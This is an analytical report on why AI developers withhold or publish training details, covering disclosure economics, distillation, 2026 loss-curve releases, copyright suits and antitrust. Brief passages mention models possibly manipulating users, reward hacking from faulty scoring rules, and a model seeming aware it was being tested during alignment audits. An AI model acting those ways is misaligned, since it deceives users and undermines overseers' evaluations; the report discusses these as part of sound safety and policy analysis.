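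In *Linking industry concentration to proprietary costs and disclosure*, Lang and Sul (2014) describe the existing evidence as mixed. They argue that theory gives no strong prediction about how concentration affects disclosure, that relevant measures of concentration are hard to construct, and that researchers struggle to identify which disclosures would help a rival. The last problem affects measures of disclosure generally. An earnings forecast, for example, may reveal very little to competitors, so a company's reluctance to issue one is weak evidence about how it treats its technical secrets.

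The evidence is stronger when outsiders know that a manager has the information, because ignorance can't then explain the silence. For example, Smith cites research in which companies redacted parts of contracts that they had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in which managers refused to answer investors' questions about amounts of money, locations and timing. The motive is still uncertain, because a redaction can hide either an embarrassing term or a valuable one. Similarly, researchers have suggested that managers who conceal how individual divisions are performing may be hiding poor results from shareholders as well as profitable lines from rivals.

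Other evidence conflicts with the simple threshold model. Managers often volunteer bad news, which they would rarely do if they disclosed only to raise the current share price. Smith reports that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) could not reproduce the frequency of bad-news forecasts with standard models of voluntary disclosure. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet.

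Companies also compete for investors, and this seems to increase disclosure. *Management Forecasts in Crowded Sectors* examines periods when a company's share price moves closely with the rest of its sector, which gives investors less reason to single it out. Companies issue more guidance in those periods, especially about capital spending. The same rivalry could lead a company to publicise how much it will invest but hide how it will use the money.

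Companies may even disclose information to reduce competition with their rivals. In *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020) studied how American listed companies responded to tougher cartel enforcement, isolating its effect by using antitrust laws passed in the countries with which each company's industry traded. After enforcement increased, the companies shared more detailed information in their financial disclosures. The suggested explanation is that firms which could no longer safely collude in private used public documents to signal their plans to each other, so more openness between competitors is not always good for customers.

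### When firms would disclose only together

A firm that loses by disclosing alone might gain if its rivals also had to disclose. This can happen in Darrough's case of two firms that choose quantities and have private information about demand.

In this example, each firm knows half of what there is to know about demand. Each firm's information is perfectly accurate and has a variance of 100, and the products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones). The table, calculated with the formulas in Smith's notes, gives the extra profit one firm earns on average by adjusting its output to what it knows, compared with what it would earn if demand never varied.

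| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm discloses | 8 | 4 |
| Firm stays silent | 10.25 | 6.25 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 2.25 more by staying silent. The rival is in the same position, so both stay silent and earn 6.25 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had disclosed. Neither firm can fix this alone, but Darrough suggests that a regulator such as the SEC could, and that consumers might gain along with the firms.

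Firms earn more from mutual disclosure than from mutual silence only when the degree of substitution between their products is below about 0.83. If the products are identical, each firm would earn about 5.6 if both disclosed and 6.25 if neither did. Such firms have no collective action problem, because they both prefer general secrecy. A regulator that forced them to disclose would be acting against their shared interest, though perhaps for good reasons.

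The threat of regulation can sometimes substitute for regulation. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms that disclose more when they fear stricter rules, but mostly just enough to avoid them. In many cases, firms can prevent regulation only if some disclose more than others. Each firm would prefer to be among those disclosing less, so free-riding may defeat the effort.

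Adding more firms doesn't necessarily help the public. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers several parties who can each reveal evidence to the same audience. If disclosure is costly, a party that expects others to inform the audience has less reason to disclose, so the audience can end up worse off with more informants.

A universal disclosure rule would also affect leaders and followers differently. In the example above, both firms have equally valuable information, and each gains from learning the other's. If only one firm has any information, mandatory disclosure reduces its extra profit from 6.25 to 4 and raises its rival's from 0 to 4. A firm that believes it is well ahead may therefore oppose even a universal rule, while the firms behind it have good reason to support one.

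## When does an AI developer gain by hiding, and when by telling?

In the threshold model, a firm stays silent when its news would help rivals too much. How much an AI developer's news would help them depends on what it contains. Some facts about training would save a competitor months of experiments, while others would only let it see how far ahead or behind it is.

### What a rival learns

Publishing a data mixture, which can fit in a five-row table, can save a rival a lot of work. Developers look for a good mixture by training small models on different blends of sources and comparing the results. Five datasets, the number OpenAI used for GPT-3, can be blended in 1,001 ways even if every share is a multiple of 10%. Suppose a developer tries 100 of these blends, each with a thousandth of the compute planned for the final run. The trials together use a tenth of the final run's compute. For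 the run of 10^26 operations estimated earlier at $140 million, that is about $14 million. A rival that reads the winning mixture in a technical report avoids most of that expense. It would still want to run a few trials, since a blend that suits one company's filtered text may not suit another's.

How much a rival saves by learning about a filtering method depends on how precisely the developer describes it. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept only about 1% of its raw web text. A rival could download the same crawl but would have to work out which 1% to keep. Knowing only that OpenAI removed low-quality pages would hardly help, but with the scoring software and the cut-off score, the rival could repeat the filtering for little more than the cost of running the software.

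A compute figure doesn't reveal any technique, but outsiders can combine it with other facts. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, revised an earlier estimate of the company's Opus 4 models. Nesov had guessed that they used about 650 billion weights at a time and that training took about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute. The new guesses were 450 billion weights and 25,000 chips. Nesov also had to change assumptions about the number format the chips used, how efficiently they served customers, and how much text the model read per weight, and other combinations would have fitted the disclosure too. A competitor may learn more from the fact that such strong models need so little compute, because it implies that better methods exist and are worth looking for.

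Large developers also make their own estimates of each other's resources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Secrecy about total compute may therefore hide more from the public than from the nearest rival.

A research paper can reveal a whole method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and was holding back strategically valuable work on generative AI for months. A delay fits the competition explanation particularly well because, as Verrecchia pointed out, proprietary costs fade with time, so a few months can protect most of a method's value. Delaying an embarrassing or legally dangerous paper by six months would hardly help.

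### Hidden reasoning and distillation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use these steps productively. The company chose to show users only a summary of the steps.

The raw reasoning steps would be valuable to a rival because they are ready-made training data. In reinforcement learning, a model finds successful approaches by trial and error. If it solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, its developer pays for about 200 attempts to get one solution worth rewarding. A rival that can read the finished model's reasoning gets a worked solution for the price of one answer, and can train its own model to imitate it without knowing how the original developer ran its reinforcement learning.

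OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning steps. Its other main argument, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, was about safety. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating users, which required not training the reasoning to comply with company policy. It didn't want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. Willison was frustrated that customers pay for reasoning they can't see.

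The safety argument is a fair reason to keep raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but a weaker reason to keep it from outside safety researchers, who would want to see the unpolished text. Competition explains the wider restriction, because anyone with enough raw reasoning could train on it. DeepSeek's behaviour also suggests a competitive motive. Then little known outside China, it released its reasoning model R1 four months after o1 and showed users the full reasoning. It faced much the same safety question as OpenAI but had far less of a lead to protect.

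OpenAI still seems to hide the raw text of its models' reasoning. Willison describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI 3 benchmark in which OpenAI's setup preserved "opaque reasoning state" between requests. The model scored 99.9% for $19,000 with this setup, and 62.7% for $26,000 with the benchmark's default setup. OpenAI's setup also condensed long conversations, so the stored reasoning may account for only part of the gap. But a customer can evidently benefit from reasoning without reading it, so the seller loses less by keeping it secret.

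Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described it as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using it illicitly on Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and said they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, perhaps few enough to look like normal use by a busy customer.

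*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the total by company. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and coordinating software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million targeted similar skills as well as reasoning, and DeepSeek's total of about 150,000 targeted reasoning. These figures come from the accuser, but they are some of the best available evidence of what rivals will take risks to obtain. The three companies wanted examples of skilled behaviour, which developers mostly instil in post-training.

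Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also limits what secrecy can achieve. A developer can hide its model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but it has to sell answers to stay in business. Someone training on those answers doesn't need to know the developer's data mixture or how much compute it used, so fear of distillation is a poor explanation for withholding either.

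### Is there an advantage to hide?

Developers may have less to protect in their pretraining data than their silence suggests. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a critique from a European policy group, quotes in full the training-data descriptions for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's version 3 models, each a few lines long. OpenAI listed public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google and Mistral also listed synthetic data.

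Open Future suggests that companies are reluctant to admit what is already an open secret, that they all pretrain on more or less the same publicly available text. If each published its most heavily used web domains, the lists would be nearly identical. Publishing them would therefore give away no competitive secrets, but it would make the similarity hard to ignore and might lead legislators to ask how the companies should share the proceeds with the people who wrote the text. Open Future also offers a simpler explanation, that companies were waiting for someone else to publish a full summary of training data first.

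The group had not seen the datasets and presented its claim that they were the same as common knowledge. If the claim is right, competition can't be the reason companies refuse to name their sources, because rivals would learn little from a list of domains they have already crawled. Legal liability is a better explanation, since the list could help the owners of those domains bring costly lawsuits.

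The objection doesn't apply to proportions and methods. Two companies with the same crawl may filter it differently and repeat different parts of it. Open Future also limits its claim to core pretraining, and there is good evidence that developers have gained much of their advantage after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces figures on four OpenAI models from charts that Anthropic published. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

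| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored well below o3. Most of the difference must come from something other than pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

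Rivals can't download the material behind such gains from the web, as they can a public crawl. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each of which gives the model tasks and scores its attempts. Somebody has to design each one, and a single faulty scoring rule can teach the model to chase points or misbehave. A full set would save a rival years of trial and error. So competition is a good explanation for silence about post-training, a fairly good one for silence about mixtures, and a poor one for the refusal to name web sources.

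### When telling pays

DeepSeek published a now-famous training cost in its December 2024 report on its V3 model. The company put the full run at about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, or roughly $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 12% to 23% of research compute spending at two other Chinese developers. If the same held for DeepSeek, its research compute spending would have been about $25 million to $45 million.

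DeepSeek benefited from publishing the smaller number. A little-known company has to persuade people to try its product, so suspicion hurts it more than it hurts an established one, and it has fewer customers for rivals to take. Developers and potential recruits could also see from the low cost that DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good. R1, the reasoning model that followed, became known as a "Sputnik moment" for the United States.

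Just Security, a website on law and national security, has since argued that the apparent efficiency of Chinese developers didn't come from engineering alone. It cites OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. If a developer trains on a competitor's outputs, a form of distillation, its published costs leave out what the competitor spent to develop the model that produced them. The accusations, which date from February 2026, don't establish how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

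Companies that sell to businesses have a different reason to disclose. A bank or hospital that builds on a model may have to answer to its own lawyers and regulators for the model's data. This is consistent with the high scores of IBM (95) and Writer (72) on the 2025 transparency index, though both also have less to lose by disclosing than a frontier developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to businesses, but they disclosed almost nothing about compute.

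AI21 Labs, which also sells to businesses, helps to separate the two effects. In 2025 it withdrew its compute and energy figures but still scored well on how it acquires data. Business customers presumably care where the data came from and have little use for the number of operations used in training, so a company can satisfy them while withholding its technical figures.

Investors, on the other hand, want to know about money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The 2023 figure is so exact that it presumably comes from the accounts in the company's October 2026 securities filing. MiniMax and Z.ai likewise revealed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. These companies had to disclose their spending to raise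 money from the public, and they accepted that condition. A spending total shows rivals the size of the effort but not how any model works.

OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI equates the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100 chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Such large totals impress investors and may discourage competitors. But OpenAI withholds the compute used for each model, which would show how efficiently it turns chips into capability.

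A developer that is open for commercial reasons may stop when those reasons no longer apply. Meta has become less open than it used to be. Its transparency score roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, though stricter scoring may explain part of the drop. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

There is less evidence on Chinese open-weight developers. The index first scored DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025, so it can't show whether their disclosure has declined. Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025 but continued to release smaller models. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described DeepSeek's models as open-weight and not far behind the frontier. Open weights were enough for both companies to win adoption without disclosing much about their data, so they had little data disclosure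 to withdraw.

### The loss curves of November and December 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI broke with its usual silence when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki argued that developers should base shared safety standards on this measure, acknowledging that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but considering the need for common safety measures more urgent. Under the proposal, each company would adopt agreed limits and not cross one until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

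Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which he described as a reply in kind. Anthropic included three unreleased models and said the one with the lowest loss was the strongest in use inside the company. The table pairs models from similar dates. GPT-4's figure comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary of OpenAI's post, and the others come from 机器之心.

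| | March 2023 | February 2025 | Best released model, November 2026 | Unreleased model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.876 (GPT-4.5) | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | 0.313 (Claude 1) | 0.279 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.237 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 0.225 |

Readers can compare figures within a row but not between rows. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which nobody else can use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) adds that scores vary with how a developer splits text into fragments and with other differences between model families. So Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean its models predict text better.

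The trend within each row was new information. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saw this as evidence, finally, from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving. The shape of the curve is in some doubt, because OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend could be a measurement artefact.

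Competitors could also see roughly how strong a model each company was holding back, and that pretraining could still bring large gains. According to overfeed.news, an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expected further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. Rivals can't place their own models on that scale without OpenAI's test text.

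Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute the same day, in Kaplan's article and in a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, notes that labs usually keep a model's training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that publishing would hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the issue too important for continued secrecy. Still, the disclosure only set an upper bound for most of the models released in 2026 and gave no figure for any of them. As Nesov noted, Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

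### Why disclose then?

Both companies described their disclosures as a step towards slowing AI development together, and their behaviour partly supports this. They could hardly agree on a limit to loss without some idea of each other's loss. Anthropic has said that it discussed the pace of frontier development with OpenAI (财联社, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic also announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, a larger sacrifice than publishing a chart.

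OpenAI took more of a risk than Anthropic because it published without knowing whether anyone would follow. In Darrough's model, a firm that discloses alone can lose even though all firms would gain if they disclosed together. OpenAI's decision is consistent with an attempt to get other firms to disclose too. But if the two companies had only wanted to coordinate, they could have swapped the figures through a trusted third party. By publishing, they also addressed legislators, customers and investors.

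The compute disclosure is the clearest example of using disclosure to influence regulation. McCandlish used it to argue that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations misses some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The recommendation is more credible because it would add to Anthropic's own obligations. The efficiency claim also makes Anthropic's engineers look good.

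The argument over loss curves was also about regulation. OpenAI wanted any limit to centre on loss, while Anthropic preferred to combine loss with capability tests and other checks. Each published figures that supported its case. Kaplan objected that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning and that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. A cap on loss might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

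To support that last point, Anthropic released previously unpublished misbehaviour scores from automated alignment audits of four models. The scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

The companies lose little by making these disclosures, which helps explain what they chose to publish. A loss curve shows how well a model turned out, but it omits the mixture, the filters, the number of weights and the reinforcement learning environments that a rival would need to copy the result. 机器之心 described such curves as among the labs' most sensitive information, and thezvi accepted that OpenAI had made a real sacrifice. But most of the evidence for that sacrifice comes from the companies themselves, and they look more generous if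 people believe they gave up a lot.

The debate over slowing down helps explain the timing of these disclosures, and so do the companies' improved results. The low risk of disclosure doesn't, because a loss curve would have revealed just as little about methods in 2024. As thezvi observed, OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Had OpenAI published the curve at the end of 2025, many readers would have concluded that pretraining had stalled. Anthropic's curve was also flat from mid-2024 to early 2025 and much steeper in 2026. Both companies published their curves when the results looked good, as a firm in the threshold model would.

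Safety and self-interest were both reasons to publish in late 2026, so the two posts alone can't show which mattered more. The companies' next disclosures may be more informative, because a developer that wants to impress investors would be tempted to stop publishing when its curve flattens, while one that wants a shared limit should continue. After Anthropic's post, some readers called on Google to publish its own curve. Google's response will matter too, because if only two of the leading developers observe a limit, the third could overtake them.

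## How does legal liability discourage developers from naming their data?

A list of web sources can be very useful to a copyright owner, even if it is of little use to a rival that has crawled the same web. Meta's Llama models are the clearest case. Meta named its sources for the first model, writers sued over one of them, and Meta then described the next model's data in a single phrase.

### Meta's missing table

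*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first Llama models that February and listed their seven data sources in a table. Common Crawl made up 67% of the training mix and C4 another 15%. Code from GitHub, Wikipedia and a category called "Books" made up 4.5% each, and scientific papers and the question site Stack Exchange supplied the rest. The table also gave the size of each source and how many times the model was trained on it, which was 2.23 for the 85 gigabytes of books. The accompanying text named two book collections: Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and Books3, part of a public dataset called the Pile.

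Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden, all published writers, sued Meta on 7 July 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) traced their books into Llama using public information:

1. Meta's paper named Books3 as a source.
2. A 2020 paper by EleutherAI, the research group that assembled the Pile, reported that Books3 came from a site called Bibliotik. The complaint describes Bibliotik as a shadow library, a site that gives away books regardless of copyright.
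3. The person who compiled Books3 had said publicly that it contained all of Bibliotik, 196,640 books.
4. Anyone could download Books3 and look for a title. The writers attached a list of their own books that were in it.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which Meta published twelve days after the complaint, disclosed much less than before about data but roughly as much about compute.

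| | Llama 1, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Seven, with sizes | "A new mix of publicly available online data" |
| Share of each source | Disclosed | Withheld |
| Filtering | An account for each source | Brief remarks on personal information and on repeating factual sources |
| Amount of text | Up to 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Hardware for the largest model | 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days | 1.7 million chip-hours on A100s |

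Readers could still estimate compute with the rule of thumb used earlier for GPT-3. The largest Llama 2 model needed about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

### Did the lawsuit cause the change?

The dates barely support that claim. According to the writers' *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023), Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so it had chosen the data, and probably drafted most of the paper, before they sued. Someone could have deleted a table at the last minute, but the writers didn't allege that.

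They alleged instead that Meta expected lawsuits. In November 2020 Tim Dettmers, a Meta researcher, asked members of EleutherAI on a public chat server whether the Pile raised legal concerns. A month later Dettmers reported that Books3 was "recommended to avoid" on the advice of Meta's lawyers.

Yet Meta used Books3 for Llama 1 and named it, so its lawyers' doubts weren't enough to stop it from doing so. Other things changed between the release of Llama 1 in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's data in March. Meta had licensed Llama 1 only for research, but it allowed commercial use of Llama 2. It also began to rely on a riskier source, the shadow library LibGen. *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), by Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Meta downloaded LibGen in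 October 2022 to test its value and decided to train on it in spring 2023, after the question had reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

Meta said publicly that it withheld its data mixes "for competitive reasons", which the writers called a pretext. The explanation is reasonable for the proportions, which Meta had changed since Llama 1, but less convincing for the names of the sources. Chhabria's order gives a single list of sources for Llama 1 and Llama 2, including Books3, and the Llama 1 paper had already published those names. Repeating them for Llama 2 would have told rivals little, but it would have given the writers an admission about a second, commercial model.

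The most direct evidence of a legal motive concerns LibGen. Mary Cronk Farrell's *departing from history to share a very personal story*, an author's newsletter, reproduces press coverage of a court filing that quotes an internal Meta email. The email listed ways to reduce legal exposure, including searching the LibGen files for words like "stolen" and "pirated" and not disclosing that the files were used: "We would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train." These quotations suggest that people at Meta saw non-disclosure as legal protection, but the writers' lawyers selected them, and they don't explain why the Llama 2 paper omitted Books3.

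According to the same coverage, some decision-makers at Meta considered LibGen "essential" for matching the best models' scores. If so, competition gave Meta a reason to use legally risky data, which it then had a legal reason to hide. This makes competition and legal risk hard to separate as explanations for its secrecy.

### How the cases came out

In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled on whether Meta's training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He gave most weight to whether the copying would harm the market for the original works.

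Meta won narrowly. The writers, by then thirteen of them, argued that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments, partly because nobody could make Llama produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from their books. A third argument, that AI models could flood the market with competing books, might have succeeded, but the writers offered no evidence for it. Chhabria added that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. His ruling affects the rights of only those thirteen writers.

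Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that he found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

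The settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,109 per work. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed 440,490 of them, and cites a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that the payment for each claimed work will be $3,127 after legal fees and costs. Authors generally split this equally with their publishers. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for the whole list. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent for other developers. Anthropic also still faces lawsuits from 100 authors and publishers who opted out.

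Rulings in 2026 have made the way a developer obtained its data more important. In June, *Order Denying Metas motion to dismiss* (Lee, 2026) let the owners of adult films proceed with their suit against Meta for allegedly downloading and uploading their work through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta must face an adult-film studio's copyright suit* (2026), the judge held that the owners needn't prove Meta trained on the films, because the alleged downloading was itself infringement. The owners had traced thousands of downloads to 47 of Meta's corporate internet addresses, so they didn't need Meta to name its data.

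*Kadrey* has moved in the same direction. MLex reports that the remaining claims include allegations that Meta distributed books through BitTorrent and enabled others to copy them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) lists 25 February 2027 as the hearing date for the distribution claim.

### What silence achieves

A developer that names a data source gives plaintiffs evidence that they would have to search for if they sued a rival that had used the same data without saying so. In the amended complaint against Meta, the plaintiffs could say that the company had "admitted" using Books3 for Llama 1. For Llama 2, they made the allegation only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

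Suppose a developer trained on 100,000 pirated books and would owe $3,000 per book, or $300 million, if it lost in court. If naming the source raises the chance of losing from 30% to 60%, disclosure costs the developer $90 million on average. That is over six times the $14 million that a rival in the earlier example might save by learning a data mixture. This cost has the same effect as the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's threshold model, but the money goes to copyright owners, so even a monopolist would face it. A developer with rivals also has to compete against companies that used the same books and didn't disclose it.

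Silence protects a developer less once a case reaches discovery, when courts can make each side hand over evidence. Neither Llama paper named LibGen in its account of the training data, but discovery revealed that Meta had used it and had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) also reports the writers' allegation that a Meta employee admitted removing copyright information from the LibGen files. In the example above, if discovery left a silent developer with a 50% chance of losing, naming the source would cost only $30 million.

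But discovery requires a lawsuit, and this one began with a source that Meta had named. That disclosure led to several that Meta was forced to make, which gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to prevent the first one. Staying silent also gives a company more time before its sources become public. The LibGen filings became public in January 2025, eighteen months after the writers sued and nine months after Meta released Llama 3. Even then, the public got only selected emails and memos, which can't replace a table of sources.

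EleutherAI also faced consequences for its openness. The writers quoted its public chats as evidence that Meta had known of the legal problem. By October 2023, two websites had stopped offering Books3 after copyright complaints, and EleutherAI had removed the chats from public view.

### Would clearer law bring the names back?

A final ruling that training is fair use would remove much of the legal risk of naming data for developers that obtained their copies lawfully. It would help less with pirated copies, because naming a shadow library would still reveal how the developer got the books. No such ruling is close in *Kadrey*. In July 2026, Chhabria made the writers wait to appeal until the question could reach the appeals court together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

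The two rulings of June 2025 are a weak test of whether liability discourages disclosure. Both favoured developers on training, yet the brief data descriptions that Open Future criticised all came later that year. But developers still had good reason to be careful, because Chhabria had told future claimants which argument to make and Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion for its downloads. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) counts dozens of similar lawsuits by copyright owners.

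Licensing would let a developer name a source without admitting to unlicensed use, but Meta found it difficult. The rights to license books for AI training usually belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meta gave up on licences after confirming that LibGen contained most of the works certain publishers were offering. A developer that licenses only some of its data may also hesitate to list its licensed sources, since owners missing from the list might ask why they weren't paid.

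Developers can name their data freely if it carries little legal risk. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how the Pile went offline and was replaced by the Common Pile. The new dataset contains eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text, and its creators released two models trained on it. This supports the liability explanation, although research groups also have less to fear from competitors than Meta does. Clearer copyright law would probably lead developers to name some of their datasets again, but not to disclose the proportions they use, which would still be valuable to rivals.

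### Antitrust limits on sharing

Naming their data would be less risky for developers if they all did it at once, because claimants could no longer single out the one that did. Unless a law required publication, competitors would need to coordinate to some extent, which can be risky under antitrust law.

US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can infer an agreement from conduct. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, but it is risky if it helps companies coordinate prices or output. Disclosing the sources for an old model is probably fairly safe. Future training runs, release dates, and the prices developers pay for data are more sensitive. Developers that knew each other's offers to publishers could keep those offers low.

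A lawsuit from September 2026 tests how far this risk extends to public statements. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Their main evidence is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September urging companies to slow down together, and the public agreement of the other three companies' leaders the same day. The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

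Public statements are easier to defend than private exchanges because an essay can inform customers and persuade legislators, whereas a private swap of training schedules would benefit only competitors. But publication isn't a complete defence. The study by Bourveau and colleagues described earlier suggests that companies can coordinate through public documents, and the subscribers allege that an essay and three replies amounted to an agreement. Even if the subscribers lose, private exchanges could still be illegal.

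Amodei foresaw this problem and wanted the US government to mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. Until it does, a company that wants its rivals to know something has a legal reason to publish it alone and explain why, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves.

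## When is secrecy justified by security, and what does defence history show?

Some facts might be dangerous to publish even if a developer had no competitors and couldn't be sued over copyright. OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's details, and Google has cited reverse engineering and data poisoning. These security reasons depend on what an attacker could do with a specific piece of information, so they may justify withholding some training details but not others.

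### What an attacker could do with the facts

Someone who wants to steal a finished model needs to know where the developer stores the weights, who can open the files and what defences protect them. Knowing the number of training operations, or the names or proportions of the data sources, doesn't help. But a developer that publishes its methods, such as its filtering code, gives a thief something they would otherwise have to break in to get. The loss is the same whether the reader works for a foreign intelligence service or a competitor, so a developer can truthfully cite security as a reason to withhold the code while worrying mainly about competitors.

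A hostile state would gain most from methods that make scarce chips go further. A data mixture that saves a tenth of the compute is worth about as much as a tenth more chips. The state would gain almost nothing from learning that a developer used Common Crawl, which anyone can download. The number of operations used in training falls between these two. It reveals no method, but it can be evidence that better methods exist, as Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 was.

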